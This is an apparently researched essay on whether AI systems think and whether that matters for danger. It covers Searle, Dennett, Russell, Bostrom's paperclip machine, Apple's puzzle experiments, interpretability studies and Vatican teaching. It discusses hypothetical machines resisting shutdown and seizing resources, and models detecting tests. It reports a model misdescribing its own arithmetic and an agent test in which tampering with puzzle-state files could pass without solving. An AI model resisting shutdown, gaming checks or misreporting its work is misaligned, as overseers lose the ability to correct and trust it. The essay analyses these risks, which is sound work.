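In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström grants everything Searle says about consciousness. He starts from Searle's admission that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can form new desires, such as a desire for Manchester United to win the league, so a duplicate that behaves in the same way must contain some structure that plays the same part in producing its behaviour. Häggström calls this a "z-desire", where the *z* stands for "zombie", the philosophers' name for something that behaves like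 a conscious being but has no experience. Searle must therefore either accept that a duplicate of someone who came to want humanity dead would have a z-desire for humanity to die, or withdraw his admission.

Nobody has built such a duplicate, so Häggström also uses an ordinary chess program. The program uses a function to score each position and chooses moves that lead to high scores. Suppose that one of the function's many adjustable numbers is a bonus for having both rooks on the c-file, the third column of the board, when the pawns stand in a certain way. The bonus starts at zero. The program plays thousands of fast games against a copy of itself whose bonus is slightly higher, and if the copy wins more often, the program adopts the higher bonus. After many rounds, the bonus may be large.

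The program will then tend to move its rooks to the c-file in such positions, though no programmer told it to. In Häggström's terms, it has formed a z-desire to put them there. The opponent has to deal with those rooks even if Searle insists that this isn't a real desire, that moving them wasn't a real choice and that the program isn't really playing.

Häggström's chess example answers the suggestion that a machine's apparent aims all come from its designers. The designers chose the aim of winning, but the aim of doubling the rooks came from the program's training. The example doesn't show that a machine could both form a z-desire to wipe out humanity and carry it out. A chess program can choose only among legal moves in a game with fixed rules, and a machine that could plan in the whole world would need abilities that the chess program doesn't demonstrate. But whether anyone can build such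 a machine is an engineering question, and the Chinese room doesn't bear on it.

David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes consciousness seriously, avoids the dispute in a similar way. The online forum thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) includes his proposal to measure a system's intelligence entirely by its behaviour. He argues that systems that produce apparently superintelligent output will transform the world whether or not they are truly intelligent.

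### Dennett's intentional stance

Searle thought that talk of what machines want or know was metaphor. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, he said, because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He scorned McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our children do, he wrote, then the mind is everywhere, and a science of the mind can no longer explain what makes minds special.

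The philosopher Daniel Dennett, Searle's opponent for decades, thought such talk could be more than metaphor. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses the thing's physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts it will act on those beliefs and desires.

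A chess computer was one of Dennett's favourite examples. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so Kasparov could not have predicted its moves by following its circuits or program, but he could do fairly well by assuming it wanted to win and would see any simple threat. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a wide variety of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense there is. He could say that the thermostat has them in a very thin sense, since its design already explains the few things it does.

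Searle and Dennett disagree about what a belief is, but this makes little difference to anyone trying to predict what a dangerous machine will do. Suppose a machine behaves as if it wanted to stay switched on. Its operators should expect it to avoid actions that would lead them to switch it off, whether they accept Dennett's theory or say "as if" every time they describe what the machine wants. Searle denied that there was anything mental behind as-if psychology, but he did not deny that it can be useful for prediction.

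The intentional stance can also mislead. Someone who took it towards Knight Capital's trading program might have expected the program to look for a way round any attempt to stop it, which it could not do. The stance is justified only if its predictions come true, particularly when somebody changes the circumstances. If an operator blocks one route and the system finds another to the same result, it is reasonable to say the system has a goal. If it keeps doing the same thing, it is better to describe its mechanism.

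### Russell's unconstrained variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also worked at Berkeley, explained the danger without mentioning beliefs or feelings. In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, he wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision can be expected to serve the objective people have given the machine. That objective may leave out some of what people care about, so a decision that serves it better can be worse by their standards.

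Russell described this in general terms. He said that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables in its world, it will often push the others to extreme values.

An invented example with two variables shows why. A program divides a town's 100 units of water a day between the farms and the river. The program's score is the number of units that go to the farms, because nobody thought to include the river. But the town wants both to get some water. Suppose the value to the town is the farms' share multiplied by the river's share, so that it is zero if either gets nothing.

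| Water for the farms | Water for the river | Program's score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The program takes water from the river because every unit left there lowers its score by a point, not because it is hostile to the river. A mediocre program that only reached 70 would still give the town 84% of the best possible value, while a perfect one would dry up the river. A more skilful program is therefore worse for the town, as with the boat that circled the lagoon.

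The town could add a rule that the river must get at least 30 units. The best allowed score would then be 70, and the town would be nearly as well off as it could be. But if the program could also draw on the next village's wells, and nobody had mentioned these either, it could raise its score by emptying them.

Not every incomplete objective leads to disaster. Russell said "often", and the example depends on a conflict between what the objective includes and what it leaves out. If the river had its own supply that the farms could not use, interfering with it would not serve the program's objective. If the farms needed a healthy river to grow anything, the objective would require protecting it. But people and their machines need many of the same things, including land and energy, so such conflicts would not be rare.

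Searle could object that the program doesn't really prefer one division of the water to another. He would be right in his own terms, but the program's division of the water would still have dried up the river.

### Pinker's objection and the paperclip machine

The psychologist Steven Pinker had a different reason for doubting that clever machines would turn on us. He argued on the website Edge that frightening stories about AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but the goal comes from somewhere else, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human beings sometimes want to dominate others because natural selection shaped their ancestors, and nobody has to build that desire into a machine.

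Bostrom agrees that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal. His reply concerns *instrumental* goals, which are worth having because they help with something else, as people want money for what it buys. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual examples as survival, more resources, greater cognitive ability and keeping one's present goals. These would help with nearly any final goal, so machines with very different final goals might all pursue them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It is the most common explanation of why clever machines might take control, an outcome Turing predicted in 1951 without explaining.

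Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It can make more paperclips with more metal and energy, so it has a reason to take whatever it can get, including what people need to live. If it can foresee that people might switch it off, it also has a reason to stop them, because it would then make no more paperclips. None of this requires a wish to dominate, and he makes the same point about a machine that only calculates the digits of pi.

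He is more careful than the story suggests, and says only that the machine would have such reasons "in many situations". The goal has to be open-ended, because a machine with the goal of making exactly a hundred paperclips might make them and stop. The machine also has to predict the effects of its actions well beyond its immediate task, and have some means of acting on those predictions. Deep Blue's goal of winning did not lead it to acquire more computers, because it considered only chess moves. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also asked why anyone clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Testing would help, but it would be harder if the machine could detect when it was being tested.

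The writer Erik Larson argues in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that thought experiments like this one reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. He discusses one from 1714, in which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a person could walk around in it as if it were a mill. Leibniz said the visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained a perception.

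Larson's criticism is fair if someone treats the paperclip machine as a forecast. The story is no evidence that anyone will build such a machine, and its vividness may make the danger seem more likely than it is. But the story also illustrates an argument about goals and means, and researchers can check that argument by experiment as well as by intuition. They can give a system a task, offer it a chance to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and see what it does.

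The same criticism applies more strongly to the Chinese room. As with Leibniz's mill, we imagine looking inside a machine and finding no understanding there. Whether we *would* find understanding if it were there is a matter of intuition, and no one has proposed an experiment that would settle it.

### How consciousness might still affect the danger

VanRullen, a researcher in France, asks whether consciousness would make an AI system more dangerous. He treats consciousness as separate from intelligence, by which he means the ability to achieve goals in many environments. In his view, the threat to human existence rises with intelligence and does not depend directly on consciousness. He imagines a magic wand that makes a present-day program conscious without making it more intelligent. The program would still have roughly the intelligence of a cockroach or a mouse, and he finds it hard to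 see how it could lead to doomsday. He admits that the comparison is contentious, but his argument does not depend on it.

He quotes a similar thought experiment by Russell, in which someone analyses a program and finds that running it will lead to the destruction of the human race. She then learns that running it will also produce a conscious machine. Russell says that this should not change her prediction at all.

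*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not discuss consciousness. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a comparison with arms as well as the one with submarines. A human arm needs blood to work, but nobody considers a robot arm defective for lacking it. They guess that a superintelligent machine would likewise manage without conscious experience, though it would have to be very good at modelling itself. They say their argument doesn't depend on this guess.

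The comparison with blood shows that one design may not need what another depends on, but not that consciousness is like blood in this respect. VanRullen considers the alternative, which he calls "conscious supremacy", a term he borrows from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. Some scientists think that consciousness helps with general reasoning or with forming new concepts. If some of these abilities are impossible without it, machines that lack it will eventually stop improving.

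Searle's defenders could build a better argument on this idea. If superintelligence requires consciousness, and computation never produces consciousness, then no computer will be superintelligent, and the danger Bostrom describes will never arise. This argument avoids the mistake about malice, but Searle could not have used it without withdrawing his admission that a computer might duplicate everything a brain outwardly does. Its prediction could also fail, since each new ability that ordinary programs acquire leaves fewer that might require consciousness. And if consciousness did prove necessary, VanRullen expects that companies would build it, deliberately or by accident, as long as it was possible. The machines capable enough to be dangerous would then be conscious.

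Consciousness might also reduce the danger. VanRullen says several researchers have suggested that a machine with feelings could empathise with people and so be less inclined to hurt them. He presents this only as a possibility, and notes that people are conscious and have still produced nuclear weapons and global warming. He also mentions a case in which people mistreat a conscious machine because they refuse to believe it is conscious, and it turns against them. This is the only story in the debate that closely resembles the rebel machine of popular fiction, and it requires the machine to have the kind of real motive Searle was talking about.

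In *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) draws the opposite lesson and proposes that engineers design AI systems so that no reasonable theory of consciousness could apply to them. The simplest example is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with an output. Almost nothing happens inside it for a theory of consciousness to apply to. A table that could hold a conversation would be impossibly large, so Hoel looks for ways to make real networks more like lookup tables.

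He thinks this would make AI safer and also prevent it from suffering. A system with good reason to believe it is not conscious would have no self-interested reason to resist being shut down. It also could not conclude that its welfare outweighed everybody else's. Hoel worries about a utilitarian AI that counts itself as a huge source of happiness and decides it would be morally right to replace humanity. People might reach the same conclusion on its behalf. Proof that the machine felt nothing would undermine both arguments.

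Hoel's proposal depends on the machine responding to moral reasons. The paperclip machine would resist being shut down because shutdown would mean fewer paperclips, and proof that the machine has no feelings would not change that. Hoel accepts part of this objection. He says that a non-conscious AI might still resist shutdown for the sake of some greater good, and that deception, reward hacking and misuse would remain problems.

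Hoel and Searle would agree that it is valuable to know that a machine is not conscious, but Searle thought he already knew this about every digital computer. Hoel thinks the benefits will not appear without proof, because people and machines will go on acting on their doubts. On Searle's view, the machine also could not really believe that it lacks consciousness. Hoel's plan would have to rely on what Häggström would call a z-belief, and there is no reason it shouldn't work if z-beliefs guide behaviour as well as Häggström says.

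### What survives of Searle's case

If computers are not conscious, Searle is right that they will never resent us or enjoy our suffering. That rules out many science fiction scenarios, though a language model might still act out a revenge story because it has learnt such stories from human writing. Searle is also right that misuse remains a danger. He found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human being they could recognise.

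Searle also has a strong case about guilt. If a machine has no real motives, it cannot be guilty of anything, and a company whose program harms someone cannot blame the program. His view also matters for safety, because switching off a machine that feels nothing does not wrong it, so its owners need not hesitate for its sake.

The Chinese room is most useful as a warning about trust. Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review, did not find Searle's essay reassuring, because people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. He thought this was more dangerous than any future superintelligence. Searle's thought experiment shows how people can make this mistake, since those outside the room get perfect answers in Chinese and naturally assume that somebody inside understands the language.

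## Apple's puzzle experiment and whether language models reason

The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules somebody else wrote, but a language model's rules come from training on text, so a sceptic about today's models needs an argument about what a system can learn from text. The best-known one is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Like Searle, the two linguists separate the form of language from its meaning, which they say connects that form to something outside language, such as a speaker's aim. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

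### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, and it manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

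Bender and Koller also put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped someone facing a bear. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which shows that a system trained mostly on text can pass such a test. But the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text includes hunting manuals and survivors' stories. Bender and Koller can still say that the chatbot doesn't know what a bear is, since their argument is about thinking as understanding. Many current models are also trained on images, so an argument about systems that learn from form alone only partly applies to them.

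A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The paper called such models dangerous, though people now quote the phrase "stochastic parrot" mainly to belittle them. According to UW News, the University of Washington's news service, the harms the paper described include the perpetuation of racism and significant environmental damage.

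One danger in the paper follows from the lack of meaning. As with ELIZA, readers find a meaning in fluent text that nobody put there. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The harm came from misplaced trust, and more fluent software could make this worse because readers are more likely to check a clumsy translation.

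### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published an experiment that many people took as proof that Bender had been right. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), critics treated it as conclusive evidence that the latest models were mere stochastic parrots. But Bender and Koller's claim was about meaning rather than performance, which is what the experiment measured.

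Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because the questions may have appeared in the models' training text. With puzzles, they could raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules, and a simulator could check every move. They used four:

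- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves them all to another peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In *Checker Jumping*, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With *n* of each colour this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
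- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless his own is present.
- In *Blocks World*, the player restacks lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers mainly compared reasoning and ordinary versions of two systems, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Most could write up to 64,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one.

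On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the extra text helped the reasoning models do better than the ordinary ones. On hard puzzles, both kinds got almost no answers right. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs.

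The length of a solution did not predict where a model would fail. The reasoning version of Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, usually making a mistake by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger river crossings. If so, the model solved the tower partly from memory.

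Two other results surprised the researchers more. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers also gave the models a step-by-step algorithm for the solution. Following an algorithm should be much easier than devising one, but the models still failed at about the same point.

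The recipe for the tower settles every move, so the result is strong evidence about that puzzle. It is weak evidence about the checkers, because the recipe there is much less help. Following it means trying every possible move and going back whenever the model gets stuck, which can take far more steps than the solution itself. A person given those instructions might reasonably ignore them.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

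The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen blamed the design of the experiment rather than the models. He credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.

His argument about output limits depends on how long the solutions are. Before the largest disc in a tower of *n* can move, the other *n* − 1 have to be on the spare peg. Then the largest disc moves once, and the others have to move on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* discs, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. One disc takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1.

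Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write a move. The last two columns of the table, which relate to another explanation, show the chance of a perfect solution if a model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance at 99% per move | Chance at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
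| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero | 2% |

Listing the moves for 13 discs would take more than 81,000 tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 could not do it however well it reasoned. Apple's researchers have since dropped the towers of more than 12 discs. But the list for eight discs takes up about 4% of the limit, so the limit can't explain why models failed there. An early version of Lawsen's paper assumed that the models had to write out the whole list again at every step, in which case they would have run out of tokens beyond about seven discs. He corrected this, and accepted that the collapse comes well before the token limit.

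He then argued that the models choose to stop early, citing a model's remark that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain the attempts that break off, but not those that contain an illegal move. In Apple's tests with ten discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 100 of 1,023.

Lawsen's objection to the river crossings is correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked models as failing it. The researchers have now removed those cases. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

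Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossing puzzles, and it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same trip 99 times. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work and no such trick exists. Still, the 100-pair puzzle requires 197 crossings without an error, which shows that a long answer is not an obstacle in itself.

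Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm figure. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is a standard exercise and probably in the training data, so the models may only be recalling it. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration, and cite the Chinese room to show that using a tool well need not involve understanding the problem. This is a fair answer if the question is whether a model can reason through the moves by itself, but letting it write the program is a better test of what it can get done.

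### Small errors in long solutions

Another explanation is that the models can follow the correct method but occasionally make a mistake. A single illegal move spoils the whole solution, so even a low error rate can produce an apparent collapse. In the table, a model that gets 99% of moves right solves most towers of five discs but almost none of ten. The graph drops sharply, even though accuracy per move stays the same, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves.

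*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a version of the tower in which the disc sizes have random labels, so that the model can't recite a solution from memory. The instructions tell it to choose the disc by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with the last 1 in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Although the model only had to follow this rule, its accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up.

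Shojaee and colleagues reject a version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and critics had suggested that a long answer is almost certain to include an unlucky choice. The researchers made DeepSeek's reasoning model always take the most probable token, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but not slips in general, since the most probable token can be wrong.

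But a constant error rate does not fit all of Apple's results. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests that about one move in 50 was wrong. At that rate the model would have failed nearly half of the five-disc towers, but it solved almost all of them. It also went wrong earlier with twelve discs than with ten. So either the moves get harder as the tower grows, or the model has partly memorised the small towers.

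If the model failed only because of slips, we might expect it to do better when the task is split into short pieces and it sees the board each time. Two replications tried this, with poor results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves, but often cycled without getting closer to the goal.

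In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model move one disc per turn. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each turn. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they also went in loops. The researchers conclude that the models follow fixed patterns rather than reason. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a system that returns to the same position and makes the same bad move again is not just making occasional slips.

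In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that a different way of splitting the job had solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer had a clear lead over the others. The model saw only the current position and what it needed for the next move, so it did not have to process a long history. People had designed the strategy and the voting, so this is not evidence that the model can plan, but it does show that a system can be reliable even when its main component is not.

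### Later models

The models in Apple's test are now several generations old. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hardest group of puzzles in *BeyondBench*, a larger set than Apple's. Most of the freely downloadable models tested on it could solve the tower puzzle with three to five discs but failed completely with six or more.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeds at planning problems with stacks of blocks. Its chain of thought grew in proportion to the length of the plan, with no sign of the drop that Apple had found. The model also did well when the researchers disguised the problem, which makes it less likely that it was relying on memory. The researchers read this as evidence of "genuine topological reasoning". Some of their evidence for how the model solves the problems comes from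 summaries of its chains of thought, which may not describe the real process.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, and reports that their reasoning still breaks down as the puzzles get more complex. Models now handle more complexity before they fail, much more on some puzzles, but they still fail at some point. People also fail as puzzles get more complex, and few could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

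### Evidence from inside the models

Puzzle scores show whether a model's answer is right, but not how the model reached it. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the network out of "features", parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They used the copy to work out which features influenced which others, then checked their findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

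In one test, Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and it wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So although Claude produces one token at a time, it had selected the last word early and built the line to reach it.

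This is evidence about thinking as performance, because it shows that something like planning produced the good result. It also counters the common argument that a program that predicts the next word cannot look further ahead. It bears less directly on understanding, since a feature can stand for the word "rabbit" without any connection to rabbits. The same study found that Claude, asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, went through an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas step with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a parrot that had memorised the sentence would not do.

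The study also found that the model described its own arithmetic inaccurately. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the answer while separately working out that the last digit had to be 5, and combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learnt that explanation from people describing how they add.

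Turing told the Manchester seminar that he was conscious of his method when he added up figures on a blackboard. Claude's explanation of its sum describes a method it did not use, so it is poor evidence that the model observes its own workings, let alone that it is conscious of them. The error doesn't show that the model has no experience either, because people also misdescribe their own thinking. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose from the right-hand end of the row, then said they had chosen for quality. The arithmetic result also weakens Lawsen's case, because a model's remark that it is stopping "to avoid making this too long" may be no more accurate than Claude's account of the sum.

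In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues turned to a shared workspace of "verbalizable" representations, meaning internal states that a model can put into words. The word "workspace" recalls the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, such as speech, memory and planning. A workspace in a language model would therefore be relevant to thinking as experience for anyone who accepts the theory and thinks it applies to computers. Searle would have denied that it applies to computers. For everyone else the workspace is relevant to performance, since a result that many processes can share is useful whether or not the model is conscious of it.

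All this evidence is patchy. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. They published a selection of their successes. Those examples are enough to refute the claim that models *never* plan or reason in steps, but they can't show how often models do.

### The case that current models think

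The writer and programmer James Somers made the affirmative case in "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", published in *The New Yorker* in November 2025. According to Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, Somers defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen, a definition he partly owes to Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* (2003). Somers then talks to people who study language models and finds that predicting the next token closely resembles thinking in this sense.

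Compression matters because a model has far too little room to store all its training text. It can predict most of the text only by finding regularities that produced it. A program that has learned how to add, for example, takes up less space than one that stores a million sums, and it can also do sums that were not in the list. Limited space likewise favours finding the regularities behind plots, legal arguments and instructions for mending a tap.

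As an example of the result, Somers describes a friend who was at a playground where nobody could work out how to turn on the children's sprinkler. The friend photographed a confusing set of pipes and showed the picture to ChatGPT, which identified the equipment and suggested a yellow valve near the bottom, which worked. The islander with the bear wanted the same kind of help from the octopus.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also argues that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what came before it. He likes to cite a riddle he put to GPT-4 in 2023. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that the owner should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

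An experiment with the board game Othello gives the argument firmer support. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves. They found that it developed an internal record of which pieces were where, though it was never given the rules or a picture of a board. When they altered this record, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered position. So a model trained only on form had recovered the situation that the form was about.

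Bender and Koller could reply that a record of an Othello board is still a pattern among symbols, and that the model does not know that people play the game on a table. Whether that matters depends on what we mean by thinking. The experiment is good evidence that a model can have states that correspond to something beyond the text and guide what it does, which is a large part of what "understanding" means in ordinary life. The experiment does not show judgement, and it is no evidence of experience. Somers says that he doesn't believe ChatGPT has an inner life.

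A better objection is that the models' understanding is uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes another study from Apple, which added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 regardless of their size. All the models did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals. A child who understood subtraction well enough to solve the originals might also subtract the 5 once, but a teacher could usually correct the mistake by pointing it out.

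Developers have improved their models a great deal since that study, and a single failure of this kind shows little. But the unevenness of models' abilities is a reason to be careful with the word "understand". When we say that a person understands arithmetic, we expect her to solve the next problem too. A language model's apparent understanding of one problem is weaker evidence that it will solve the next. Somers and Hinton may be right that models understand many things, but a user who therefore trusts a model as she would trust a person may still be harmed.

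### From puzzle failures to danger

Bender and Hinton disagree about whether the models understand anything, but both think the models are dangerous. Bender worries that people will rely on text with no understanding behind it. Hinton fears systems that understand more than we do may take control. Others took Apple's experiment as good news. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* column whose headline said that superintelligence would not be taking over any time soon.

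The experiment supports some concern about malfunction and misplaced trust. If a model can lose its place in a long procedure while still writing fluently, nobody should rely on it to carry out a thousand exact steps without a check. The failure to follow a supplied algorithm is particularly relevant because companies expect models to follow the written procedures they give them.

Apple's puzzle experiment provides little evidence about misuse. Writing a convincing fraudulent message or a short piece of malware doesn't require a thousand exact steps, and a criminal can check the result and try again, so a model that fails the longer puzzles could still help someone commit a crime.

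Harm from a system pursuing a goal is the hardest case, because large harms would probably require long plans. A system that makes a wrong move every 50 steps and then stops making progress will have trouble carrying one out. This is reassuring about the models Apple tested, but the protection depends on an error rate that developers are trying to reduce. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a system that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Each of these improvements makes plans ten times as long feasible, though users would barely notice the difference in a single answer.

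Mistakes are also easier to correct in most real tasks than in the tower puzzle. A burglar who tries the wrong key can try another, and an agent whose program crashes can read the error message and rewrite it. Apple reasonably ruled out tools and second attempts because its researchers wanted to study unaided reasoning. But an agent on somebody's computer has both, and Meyerson and colleagues' million-move solution shows how much difference the surrounding software can make.

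*Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a collection of examples of agents misbehaving, includes a test based on this dispute. The test gives an agent the eight-disc tower puzzle, and its instructions mention the Apple paper. The agent can run commands on a computer and has at most 20 steps, each of which can send up to 25 moves to the puzzle. The 255 moves needed would take 11 steps, so an honest solution fits within the limit. The agent could list the moves itself or write a short program to generate them. It might also be able to tamper with the files that record where the discs are, which could take far fewer correct steps than moving them. If developers rewarded only the finished tower, training would favour tampering most in the systems that are worst at the puzzle.

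## The Vatican's account of human and artificial intelligence

The Catholic Church denies that machines think, on grounds that do not depend on how well they solve puzzles like the one Apple's researchers gave language models. It has set out those grounds in two documents. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on human and artificial intelligence from two Vatican departments, which Pope Francis approved three months before he died. His successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a letter of papal teaching, and the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* stresses that it has more authority than a departmental note. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of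 workers. The Vatican published it ten days later.

In paragraph 99, Leo says that AI systems imitate functions of intelligence but do not understand what they produce. Like Weizenbaum, he also considers them dangerous. But many of the dangers that he and the earlier note describe would remain even if the machines understood what they produce.

### Intelligence as something a whole person does

The note quotes McCarthy, who defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This definition treats thinking as performance, and the Vatican accepts that machines perform well. They produce text and images that people cannot tell from human work, and they find solutions their programmers did not foresee. But the Vatican denies that "intelligence" means the same thing for machines and humans. It holds that machine intelligence is a function,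 the production of suitable responses by whatever means, while human intelligence is a capacity of the whole person.

The account of this capacity comes largely from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He distinguished *ratio*, which is reasoning step by step, from *intellectus*, which is the direct grasp of a truth. A student uses *ratio* to check each line of a proof and *intellectus* to see why the theorem has to be true. For Aquinas, both are operations of a single intelligence, and the note adds that the grasp comes first, because argument has to start from something. A footnote credits machines with "calculative thinking", which sounds like *ratio* without *intellectus*.

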